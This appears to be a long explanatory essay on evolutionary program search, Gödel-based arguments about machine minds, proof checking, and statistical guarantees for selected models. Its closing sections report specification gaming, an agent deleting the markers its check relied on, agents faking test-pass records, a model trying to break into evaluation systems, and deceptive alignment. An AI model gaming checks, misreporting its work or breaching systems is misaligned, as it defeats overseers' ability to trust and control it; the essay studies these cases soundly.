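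Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a change made an agent worse than its parent, and later changes led to an agent better than any before it. The same thing happened in Avida, where a mutation that halved a program's fitness turned out to be essential. These cases suggest that an agent's score is not a very good guide to how well its descendants will do.

A successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine tries to deal with this by estimating an agent's potential from its clade, the agent and all its descendants, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that modifies them. The Darwin Gödel Machine had fixed rules for keeping agents and choosing parents. None of these successors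 has returned to requiring proof.

### What is still left to chance

Guided variation makes the share of good candidates much larger, so the search needs far fewer trials. A language model might immediately write a line of code that random typing would almost never produce. This is how AlphaEvolve can use only thousands of proposals, while blind evolution took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi".

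Chance still affects the result, because the model chooses its words partly at random and the system usually draws parents at random too. Two runs with the same settings can therefore produce very different programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Evolution or Illusion?* by running three evolutionary methods 40 times each on five tasks. In one task, the Heilbronn problem, the program must place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. One method, EvoX, scored 0.0296 on average and 0.0352 in its best run, which is 19 per cent higher. Another, AdaEvolve, had a higher average score than EvoX but a lower best score. Many researchers run each method only once, so they can easily misjudge which is better.

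A language model's knowledge can also limit the search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 runs and found that about 30 per cent of the lines that models added were identical to lines the search had already deleted. Blind variation would almost never reproduce deleted lines so exactly. Most of each run also went into branches that contributed nothing to the final program. On mathematical problems, tuning the numerical settings of one intermediate program often did as well as the rest of the run.

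### Evolution against repeated sampling

If a language model's proposals are good enough, cumulative selection may add little. The simplest alternative is random guessing with a much better source of guesses, which means giving the model the same task many times and keeping the best program.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared repeated sampling with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem. Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second simple method, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, matched or beat it on six. The evidence is limited, because Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. On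 the sphere problem in 11 dimensions, none of the three methods got above 438, far below AlphaEvolve's 593, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

In a second paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to sampling because they usually gave both methods the same number of proposals. An evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as a fresh sample. When they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed programs that exploited loopholes in the scoring, evolution's lead was 5 per cent or less in 11 of 15 comparisons, and sampling was very slightly ahead in another. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution led by 23 to 28 per cent.

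These figures probably understate what evolution can do with a large budget. Oved and colleagues ran out of samples and had to stop the comparison when evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded proposals. Evolution's scores were still rising, while sampling's had nearly levelled off on most tasks. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern with programs that manage mobile networks. Over 64 proposals, evolution kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But that comparison counted proposals, so it may have favoured evolution.

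Solving the Heilbronn problem well seems to take many small improvements, each building on the last, which sampling from scratch can't provide. Gideoni and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a version of the problem, repeated sampling was the weakest of their methods, while the method that showed the model earlier programs matched AlphaEvolve's score of 0.0365. That method did not use scores to choose which programs to show, so the gain may have come more from building on earlier programs than from selecting the best ones.

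Some researchers keep selection but drop most other parts of evolutionary search. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) has the model repeatedly edit the best solution found so far. The script that broke ten circle-packing records also kept only its best solution. These methods closely resemble the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, with a language model in place of random bit flips. They can work well when good programs lead directly to better ones, but the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always built on its best agent.

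How people set up a problem can matter more than any of these choices. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote one of the nine problems, an inequality from Fourier analysis, so that programs could search a larger class of functions. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. On the new version, repeated sampling, the other simple method and ShinkaEvolve all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as AlphaEvolve's. No search found this version because none of the systems could change the problem it was given.

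## Machines that might be found but not proved right

Programmers who keep whatever scores well end up with machines that nobody has proved correct, though they may hope for a proof later. The logician Kurt Gödel thought that two theorems he had published in 1931 ruled out such a proof for any machine that could prove everything human mathematicians can. In his view, people might discover such a machine by experience, but they could not prove that it was their equal, or even that all its theorems were true.

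### Gödel's two theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting assumptions, and rules for deriving other statements from them, all precise enough that a computer can check any proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger requirement.

Gödel's first theorem states that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic in it leaves some true statements about whole numbers unproved. He showed this by giving every statement and every proof its own number. Whether a given proof establishes a given statement then becomes a question about two numbers, much like whether one divides the other. He then used this code to construct a statement about numbers, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system proved G, it could also confirm by calculation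 that this proof exists, and so it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, so G is true. Krajewski (2020) explains in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* that G, though long, can be written as the claim that a particular equation has no whole-number solutions.

According to the second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system. Second-order arithmetic, which is stronger, can prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but proving second-order arithmetic consistent takes a still stronger system. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (Koellner, 2018) describes how this continues through ever stronger systems. Adding the unprovable statement as an axiom doesn't end the process, because the enlarged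 system has a new G.

### Lucas's argument against mechanical minds

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's work proves that the human mind is not a machine. Krajewski divides the argument into four steps:

1. Any machine that works by fixed rules corresponds to a formal system S, whose theorems are the statements that the machine produces as true.
2. A machine that modelled the mind would have to produce truths of arithmetic.
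3. S must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement and would be no model of a mind. So the machine can't produce S's own statement G.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true. The person can do something that the machine can't, and the same is true whatever machine anyone proposes.

Most logicians reject the argument, mainly because of its last step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if S is consistent, and S itself can prove that much. To go further than the machine, Lucas has to know that S is consistent, which can be very hard to find out. For example, W. V. Quine proposed a system of set theory called New Foundations in 1937, and logicians did not know whether it was consistent until Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw completed a computer-checked proof in 2024.

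Lucas's argument requires that people can always recognise a consistent system, and Raatikainen's *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* shows how strong that requirement is. If a conjecture that every whole number has some computer-checkable property is false, simple arithmetic can refute it by working through a counterexample. Adding the conjecture to simple arithmetic therefore gives a consistent system exactly when the conjecture is true. Anyone who could always recognise a consistent system could settle every conjecture of this form, which no mathematician can do. Raatikainen adds that our confidence in a system's consistency comes in degrees. Hardly anyone doubts Peano arithmetic, but for some very strong systems of set theory the main evidence is that nobody has found a contradiction yet.

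Lucas replied that his argument is a kind of game. An opponent who puts forward a machine as a model of the mind thereby vouches for its consistency, so Lucas doesn't have to establish it himself. But no opponent can tell in every case whether a machine is consistent, unless people already have abilities that machines lack, which is what Lucas set out to prove.

Krajewski gives a more surprising answer, building on work by several earlier logicians. Suppose Lucas has a computable method that responds to every consistent machine with a statement that the machine doesn't produce. The responses needn't be true. Krajewski proves that the set of all these responses must be inconsistent. If it were consistent, some consistent machine would produce exactly those responses. Lucas's method would have to answer that machine with a statement the machine doesn't produce, but that statement would be one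 of the responses, so the machine would produce it. Lucas could avoid this by using a method that no computer can follow, but then he would again be assuming his conclusion.

People also have limitations similar to the one Lucas found in machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* gives C. H. Whiteley's example, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true. Few people would conclude from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

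### What Gödel concluded

Gödel believed that the mind is more than a machine, but he didn't think his theorems proved it. In a 1951 lecture he claimed only that at least one of two things must be true. Either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole numbers that no human proof could settle.

Suppose that everything people could in principle prove is true, and that some machine can prove exactly the same statements. The machine then proves only true statements, so by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem there is a truth about whole numbers that it can't prove. It can't disprove that truth either, because that would mean proving something false. People can prove only what the machine can, so they can't settle the question either.

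Koellner shows that this disjunction is provable in a formal theory of truth and human provability. He deliberately favours the human side by assuming an idealised mind that knows every truth of pure logic, including those with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Even so, results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the theory's axioms do not prove that the mind surpasses every machine.

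In 1972 Gödel put the point more concretely to the logician Hao Wang, in a remark that Krajewski quotes in full. Gödel said that nothing proved so far ruled out a theorem-proving machine that is in fact equivalent to mathematical intuition, and that such a machine might even be "empirically discoverable". But nobody could prove that it was equivalent, or that it yielded only correct theorems about whole numbers.

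The second theorem explains why. Suppose people proved that everything the machine produces is true. They would then have a proof that it is consistent, since truths never contradict one another. The machine can't prove its own consistency, so people would have proved something it can't, and it would not be their equal. The same reasoning covers a machine that can prove everything people can and more.

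Gödel ruled out mathematical certainty, but Raatikainen points out that someone could still have good empirical reasons to believe that a certain formal system matches the human mind and is consistent. If a machine produced theorems for decades without anyone finding a mistake, people could reasonably rely on it, as they rely on a drug that has worked for years without a full explanation.

Gödel's remark is also limited to machines that match the whole of human mathematical ability. It doesn't cover a program that derives theorems from Peano's axioms, which is provably sound because set theory is strong enough to prove those axioms true. The idea of matching human mathematical ability is itself rather unclear. Putnam (1995), in his review *Shadows of the mind, by Roger Penrose*, observes that a typical mathematician makes mistakes, so a machine that imitated one exactly would make them too.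 Imitating an ideal mathematician would be a different achievement, and what counts as ideal is partly a question of standards.

### Constructing a machine and finding one

The American logician Emil Post had reached similar results before Gödel. *Emil Post* (Urquhart, 2008) recounts that he discovered them during a fellowship at Princeton in 1920–21, and that the excitement brought on his first attack of manic-depressive illness. He did not write a full account until 1941, after others had published.

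Post at first reasoned much as Lucas did. He wrote that once anyone has made a machine for logic, we could prove a theorem that it does not prove. On reflection, he decided that this doesn't show that man is not a machine. In a passage Krajewski quotes, he concluded only that people can't construct a machine capable of all their own thinking.

Post's sentence is right if constructing a machine means designing it, but too strong if it also covers search by trial. Suppose an engineer designs a theorem prover from axioms and rules that she can prove to be sound. She then knows that the prover is consistent, which it can't prove, so she can always do a little more than her machine. If she uses an evolutionary algorithm instead, she has to understand how it changes and scores programs, but she doesn't have to understand the program that comes out, and she may have no proof that it is sound. In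 that case, Gödel's theorems don't prevent the program from matching her ability to prove theorems.

Krajewski illustrates this with a robot called Luke. People send robots to the Moon, and the robots reproduce, mutate and compete for many generations until Luke is born, with mathematical ability exactly equal to Lucas's. Nobody could analyse Luke's program, even with a full description of a distant ancestor. No human or robot could show that Luke and Lucas were equivalent. Lucas could say that if Luke is consistent, Luke's statement G is true, but Luke could say the same about Lucas. Both might also be inconsistent without knowing it.

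### Penrose's objections

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who defends a version of Lucas's argument, doubts that Luke could ever evolve. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) he rejected the idea that natural selection might have produced an algorithm for mathematical thinking, because the slightest mutation of an algorithm would tend to make it useless.

Krajewski is willing to grant this, but replies that the question is what is logically possible, not what is likely. Logical possibility is enough to defeat a claimed proof that minds can't be machines. It is much less useful to someone hoping to find such a machine, because a search that could succeed in principle may still take far too long.

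Krajewski didn't need to concede so much, however. Many algorithms are as fragile as Penrose supposed, but some are not. In Avida, many of the populations that were also rewarded for simpler functions evolved a complex one through mutation. Large trained networks often work just as well after a small random change to every weight. How much damage a mutation does depends on how the program encodes its behavior.

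Penrose (1996) gave a different reason in a reply to his critics. An algorithm that matched human mathematicians would have to deal correctly with subtle questions about infinite sets, and such questions played no part in our ancestors' survival. He thinks selection favoured a general ability to understand, which he believes no computer can have. But if selection could favour a general ability that later proved useful in set theory, that ability might just as well have been computational, so his point about our ancestors doesn't help to show whether it was.

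In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to show that no algorithm could account for human mathematical reasoning. He considered the possible algorithms case by case, according to what people could know about them.

| What people could know about the algorithm | Penrose's response |
|---|---|
| Its rules, that it is sound, and that it matches human mathematics | Gödel's theorem rules this out |
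| Its rules, which are simple enough to grasp, but not that it is sound | Very implausible, because rules that nobody could justify would somehow always give results that people could justify |
| Not even its rules, because nobody could write them down in practice | Implausible, and no help to AI researchers, who need programs they can write down |

Putnam found a gap in this list, because a program might be fully written out and still be too complicated to understand. He imagined one that fills a volume the size of the New York telephone book. People could read any line of it, but they couldn't say whether it was likely to produce only correct proofs. Penrose had limited the middle case to rules that people can grasp and the last one to programs that they can't write down, so neither covers a program like this. It also wouldn't be miraculous if such a program always gave correct results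 and people couldn't explain why, since they often can't explain how a large program works.

This was a thought experiment in 1995, but a language model with published weights is now an everyday example. Anyone can download all the weights and run the model, but reading the weights doesn't show whether its next proof will be correct.

Penrose answered that even if nobody could understand the finished program, people would understand the process that produced it, such as a learning procedure or simulated natural selection. He argued that one could construct the corresponding formal system from this process and apply Gödel's theorem to it. If the process used chance, one could consider all the robots it might produce and let them vote, so that the majority would override random errors.

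McDermott (1995), in *Penrose is Wrong*, had already objected to the voting scheme. Human mathematicians depend on teachers and colleagues, so a fair simulation might have to include billions of copies of the universe, and nobody would have reason to think the whole collection was a sound method of proof. A simpler difficulty is that knowing exactly how a program is produced doesn't prove that it is sound. An evolutionary algorithm might be twenty lines long, and if its random numbers come from a known list, the code and the list together determine which program it will produce. Its author can still have no idea whether that program is sound.

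Penrose also has an argument that doesn't seem to require knowing beforehand that the algorithm is sound. Suppose, he says, that a formal system F contains all the methods of proof available to me. I trust those methods, so F must be sound. F must still be sound if I add the statement that I am F, and I can see that the enlarged system's statement G is true. But the enlarged system was supposed to contain everything I could see to be true on this assumption, and it can't prove G. So I am not F, whatever F may be.

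David Chalmers replied that the contradiction may come instead from assuming that we can know for certain that our own methods are sound, which can lead to a contradiction even without F. Penrose answered that he could avoid this by considering only statements that a certain computation never stops. Krajewski thinks the argument still fails, because G is itself a statement of this type. He thinks we may well be consistent but can't prove it with mathematical rigour, so nobody can use such a proof to show that we aren't machines.

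By 1996 the disagreement was partly about plausibility. Penrose accepted that Gödel's machine was not "an entirely illogical possibility" but called it very far-fetched. He found it hard to believe that mathematicians, who build their proofs from simple and obvious steps, are following an algorithm that none of them could understand. Krajewski considers this a natural attitude for a mathematician. Penrose's conclusion follows if every acceptable theory of numbers has to rest on axioms and rules that people can see to be true, but that assumption doesn't come from Gödel.

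### Why no general test can sort good programs from bad

An engineer who searches for programs might settle for less than a proof about a machine equal to human mathematicians. A tool that could inspect any candidate and report whether it will ever do a certain forbidden thing would be very useful. Rice's theorem, which the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, rules out a perfect tool of this kind.

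The theorem is about what programs do, such as which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have a certain property of this sort and others lack it, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. Prok (2016), in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, sketches a proof that works by turning such a tool against itself:

1. Suppose a tool can always tell whether a program will ever print the word "wrong".
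2. Write a new program that applies the tool to the new program's own code.
3. If the tool predicts that the program will print "wrong", the program stops without printing anything. If the tool predicts that it won't, the program prints "wrong".
4. The prediction is false either way, so the tool can't exist.

As Prok notes, the theorem is about programs in general, and people can still prove things about particular ones. A few lines of reasoning show that a program that adds two numbers and stops will never print "wrong". Software engineers have proved much more complicated programs correct, usually by designing the program and the proof together.

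Rice's theorem only excludes a test that always gives an answer and never wrongly accepts or rejects a program. A search can therefore accept only candidates that come with a proof of the desired property, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine does, but it also rejects good programs that nobody has proved to have that property.

The theorem also does not apply when there are only finitely many inputs and the program always stops, because one could in principle try every input. A neural network that makes a single yes-or-no decision from 100 yes-or-no inputs is such a program. It has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so testing them all is infeasible, but only because there are so many.

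### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Turing had an answer to arguments like Lucas's more than a decade before Lucas published his. In a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, he considered a machine that has to decide whether mathematical statements are provable. If the machine never gives a wrong answer, it will sometimes give no answer. One could instead let it try other methods and occasionally be wrong. Turing pointed out that human mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, and people give them another chance. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". In his 1948 report he added that the argument from Gödel's theorem depends on the machine never making mistakes, which intelligence does not require.

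This is a better answer than saying that people might be hopelessly inconsistent. A machine that tries a new method, finds an error and withdraws its earlier claim doesn't correspond to a single formal system whose theorems are permanent. Putnam makes the same point about programs that can revise their conclusions, and says that Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to them.

The history of mathematics supports Turing's description of people. McDermott's example is Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which had a flaw that did not become public until 1890. McDermott also points out that an error need not spread through a computer as a contradiction spreads through a formal system. A program can contradict itself about one subject and give good answers about everything else, as people do. He sees nothing in Gödel's work to prevent algorithms from being "just as good,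 and just as fallible, as human mathematicians".

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors and that they measure their work against an ideal of correct proof. He warned that if mathematical reasoning were unsound at its foundations, most of science would collapse too. But Turing needed only the premise that people sometimes assert false things, not that the foundations are unsound. A machine could also make such mistakes and correct them.

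### Checking each answer

If a machine that finds new methods will also make mistakes, and nobody can prove that its answers are always right, the practical alternative is to check each answer. This works unusually well in mathematics, because a proof in a formal system is a finite object that a simple program can check line by line without any insight into the mathematics.

Lean is the best-known proof-checking language today. A user states a theorem in Lean and supplies a proof, and a small central program, the kernel, confirms that every step follows from the rules. Someone who accepts the result has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the translation of the theorem into Lean, but not whoever wrote the proof.

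The translation needs care, because a Lean proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not be the one the user meant. In Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, since there are no negative natural numbers. Someone who forgets this can state a much easier theorem than they intended. People therefore still have to read the statement and its definitions, but these are usually far shorter than the proof.

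In 2026 AI systems produced many proofs that passed such checks. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and that the main result is proved in Lean. Nobody has proved that the model itself is sound, but the result doesn't depend on such a proof.

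Computer checking can also reveal mistakes in human proofs. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents spent 24 days producing a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, though most were minor.

Only some of the output in a large release by OpenAI had been checked in this way. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that on 6 October the company posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, which a proof checker would catch if it occurred in a step of the proof. According to the Xena Project (2026), in *...and the proof is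 checked in Lean*, about 45 per cent of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. Readers of the other roughly 400 papers have to follow the argument themselves or rely on someone else who has.

Gödel's second theorem still limits what checking can achieve. Suppose someone connects an unreliable model to Lean and releases only the theorems that Lean accepts. If Lean's axioms are sound and its kernel works, the combined system is sound too, however many bad proofs the model writes. But it can't prove that those axioms are consistent, although the people who use Lean believe they are. The system therefore isn't the machine Gödel described, and people can vouch for it partly because it accepts less than they do.

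Some tasks outside pure mathematics allow equally decisive checks:

- **Factors of a large number.** Finding them can be very hard, but anyone can multiply them together.
- **An object with stated properties.** A computer can confirm, for example, that AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices is exact.
- **A timetable.** A program can confirm that no teacher or room has two classes at once.
- **A program with an exact specification.** A model can write a proof that the program meets the specification along with the program itself, and a checker can examine the proof.

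A small change in the question can make checking much harder. For example, it is easy to confirm that an arrangement of circles fits in a square, but confirming that no better arrangement exists takes a proof. Even a proved program can still be wrong if its specification is wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in order but omits the requirement that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

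Much of what people want from an intelligent machine cannot be checked in this way. Nobody can verify a ten-year forecast on the day it is made, or compare a treatment plan with a formal definition of good medical care. A translation can be accurate and still have the wrong tone. An agent that sends a message or spends money has already acted by the time anyone can see the consequences. In such cases, people must decide whether to rely on the machine before they know whether its answer is right.

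## What a good test score guarantees about the machine selected

When people can't check each of a machine's answers, they usually judge it by its score on earlier cases. An evolutionary algorithm selects machines by their scores on such cases. This violates a condition of the usual statistical guarantees, so a guarantee for the selected machine has to be calculated differently.

### What a run without failures shows

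Suppose a machine fails in a share p of all cases, and someone tests it on n cases drawn independently at random. The chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. A machine with a higher failure rate would pass all n less than one time in twenty. So after n cases without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. This limit is 3 per cent after 100 cases and 1 per cent after 300. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million cases.

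A guarantee is still possible after a few failures, but it requires more test runs. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives the number of runs needed to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that a program controlling a simulated robot fails at most 5 per cent of the time. With no failures, 45 runs are enough. With one failure it takes 77, and with ten it takes 306, although ten failures in 306 runs is a rate of only 3.3 per cent.

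The confidence figure is the chance that the test would catch a machine worse than the limit. It is easily mistaken for the chance that a machine that passed is better than the limit. Suppose that out of 1,000 machines, ten never fail and the other 990 fail in 3 per cent of cases. To pass, a machine must complete 100 tests without failing. All ten good machines pass, but so do about 47 of the bad ones, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is nearly 5 per cent. More than four fifths of the machines that pass are therefore bad.

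The tests also have to be independent. If 300 questions are really 30 questions reworded ten times each, and a machine that can answer one wording can answer them all, the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 1. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) works out the least confidence an assessor should have when tests may be correlated, given stated assumptions about the software. Its examples are protection systems for nuclear power plants and safety systems for self-driving vehicles.

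### The best of many candidates

If 1,000 candidates each answer 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, their true accuracy is 50 per cent. Any one of them has only about 1 chance in 1,100 of getting 66 or more right, but the best of the thousand will typically score about 66. The candidate selected for that score will still get about half of its later answers wrong.

A score of 66 would have been good evidence if there had been only one candidate. An inequality proved by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding shows that the chance of a machine's score exceeding its true accuracy by ε or more, on n questions, is at most e^(−2nε²). With N candidates, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most N times as large. Setting N × e^(−2nε²) equal to 0.05 gives the margin to subtract from the winner's score:

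ε = √(ln(20N) / 2n).

For a single candidate tested on 100 questions, the margin is 12 percentage points, so a score of 66 would show an accuracy of at least 54 per cent. For the best of a thousand candidates, the margin is 22 points, so the same score would show an accuracy of at least 44 per cent, which does not rule out pure guessing. When the selected candidate makes no errors on n questions, the same correction raises the upper limit on its error rate from 3/n to roughly (3 + ln N)/n, where N is the number of candidates.

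| Candidates tried | Margin on a 100-question test | Failure limit if the winner passes 300 tests without a failure | Questions needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 1.0% | 600 |
| 1,000 | 22 points | 3.2% | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 29 points | 5.4% | 3,400 |

The correction grows slowly, so someone who tries a million random guesses needs less than six times as many questions for the same margin as someone who tries one. Cumulative selection is harder to correct for. The scores determine which candidates the search tries next, so N has to include every candidate the search might have ended with had the scores been different. A search that proposes 100 changes one at a time, accepting or rejecting each, could have ended in 2¹⁰⁰ ways. With 100 questions the margin would be 60 points, which makes the guarantee worthless, and even with 10,000 it would be 6. The actual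 inflation is usually much smaller than this worst case, but the formula can't show by how much.

It is simpler to keep some questions out of the search and use them to test only the winner. N is then 1 again, and the lucky coin-tosser can be expected to score about 50. This works properly only once. If the result is disappointing and the searchers go back to find another winner, testing it on the same questions makes those questions part of the search.

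The Darwin Gödel Machine's scores on Polyglot may show this kind of inflation. Its best agent led the starting agent by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used in the search, but by only 16.5 on the full set. The starting agent did almost equally well on both, so the 50 tasks weren't noticeably easier than the rest. Zhang and colleagues don't name selection as the cause, and with only 50 tasks, the 7.5-point difference could be chance. The agents did improve, though. About two thirds of the gain remained on the full set, and agents also beat the starting agent on a benchmark that had played no part in their evolution. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's score, and the agent evolved on Polyglot beat the starting agent on SWE-bench by 4.5 points.

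### The same training with another seed

A fair test of one machine doesn't guarantee that the same method will produce another as good. Computers generate their random numbers from a starting number called a seed. Researchers have found that networks whose training differed only in the seed can perform alike on the usual test but behave very differently elsewhere.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same training data, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of one small added layer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on sentence pairs that can't be judged by shared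 words alone. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way, the copies scored from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

The training data hardly distinguished understanding word order from matching words, so which one each copy learned depended on chance, and the standard test couldn't show which it was. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports similar differences between seeds in systems that classify photographs and medical images.

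In reinforcement learning, even the ordinary score can vary widely. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that a standard statistical test would have indicated two different methods.

Anyone who wants a guarantee about a training method has to count training runs instead of test questions. If ten runs all produce a satisfactory machine, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the method's failure rate is still 26 per cent, however many questions each machine answered. For a large language model, even ten runs would cost far too much. A developer with one good model can test it thoroughly, and copying its weights preserves whatever luck went into it. But one good model is weak evidence about what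 the next training run will produce.

### High scores that nobody intended

All these calculations count a success on the test as a success at the intended task. In specification gaming, a candidate scores well in a way that the designers of the fitness function didn't intend, so a machine can be useless even if its score is accurate.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of evolved systems that scored well without doing the intended task. Several concern GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each repair by how many tests it passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program always return an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct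 output, which researchers had stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that program and all the others in its generation.

Someone who read these programs could soon see what was wrong, and fresh test data would have exposed some similar tricks, but only if it didn't share the old data's flaw. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks did very well with almost no internal connections, while ignoring most of what they could sense. The experiment always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every second object. Such a network would pass any number of new tests that kept the pattern, and the 3/n limit would be correct for those tests. The researchers fixed this by presenting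 the objects in random order.

Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions as a kind of "greatest hits", so the collection doesn't show how often such things happen, though they think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got proper repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. But they first had to notice the problem, which depended on the result being odd enough for someone to look.

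Language models have made the tricks more elaborate. While the Darwin Gödel Machine was running, the language model in its agents sometimes wrote what looked like a command to run a program's tests, followed by a report that they had all passed, although no tests had been run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with Clune's laboratory, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false record became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent went on as though its changes had passed. The company counts this as gaming the reward. Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination, and report that it tended to happen when the model's input had become very long. Their description seems better for this case, because SWE-bench runs its own tests and a made-up record would not have improved the score.

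Zhang and colleagues set the system to evolve agents that didn't invent records of tool use. They inserted special markers into the record whenever an agent really used a tool, so if the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model must have been imitating a tool's output. An agent could score up to 2, with the second point available only if the first check found no invented output. One agent reached 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Another clearly gamed the test, getting a perfect 2.0 by removing the markers the check relied on, despite an explicit instruction not to.

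The agents couldn't see the code for the check while they modified themselves, and gaming was more frequent in experiments where they could see it. The researchers caught the perfect scorer by reading the archive, which records every change. That wouldn't have worked if the search had changed network weights instead of code.

Similar behaviour has appeared in tests of much stronger models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built an automatic monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations, and treats the counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one test of hacking ability, a mistake in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

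### Whether a selected system aims at its score

Even when the fitness function rewards exactly what its designers want, the machine it selects may pursue something else. Natural selection scored our ancestors by how many surviving descendants they left, yet few people try to have as many descendants as possible, and many use contraception. Selection favoured wanting things like food, sex and company because those wants led to descendants, and people kept them after the connection weakened.

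Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the same could happen in machine learning. A trained network might itself become an optimiser, a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that achieve some objective. Training evaluates only the network's behaviour during training, so two objectives that lead to the same behaviour there get the same score. The score therefore gives no reason to expect that the network has the intended objective.

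Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a case they called deceptive alignment. Suppose a system has an objective its developers didn't intend, and it understands that it is in training and that the developers will change it if it behaves badly. If it expects more freedom later, behaving well now is the best way to achieve its own objective, and it will score as highly as a system with the intended objective. Hubinger and colleagues presented this as a possibility and did not claim to know how likely it was.

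Langosco and colleagues (2022) found a simple version of the gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the network generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before. This doesn't show that the network had an objective in Hubinger's sense, since a habit of moving right would produce the same behaviour, but the result is much the same for someone relying on the machine.

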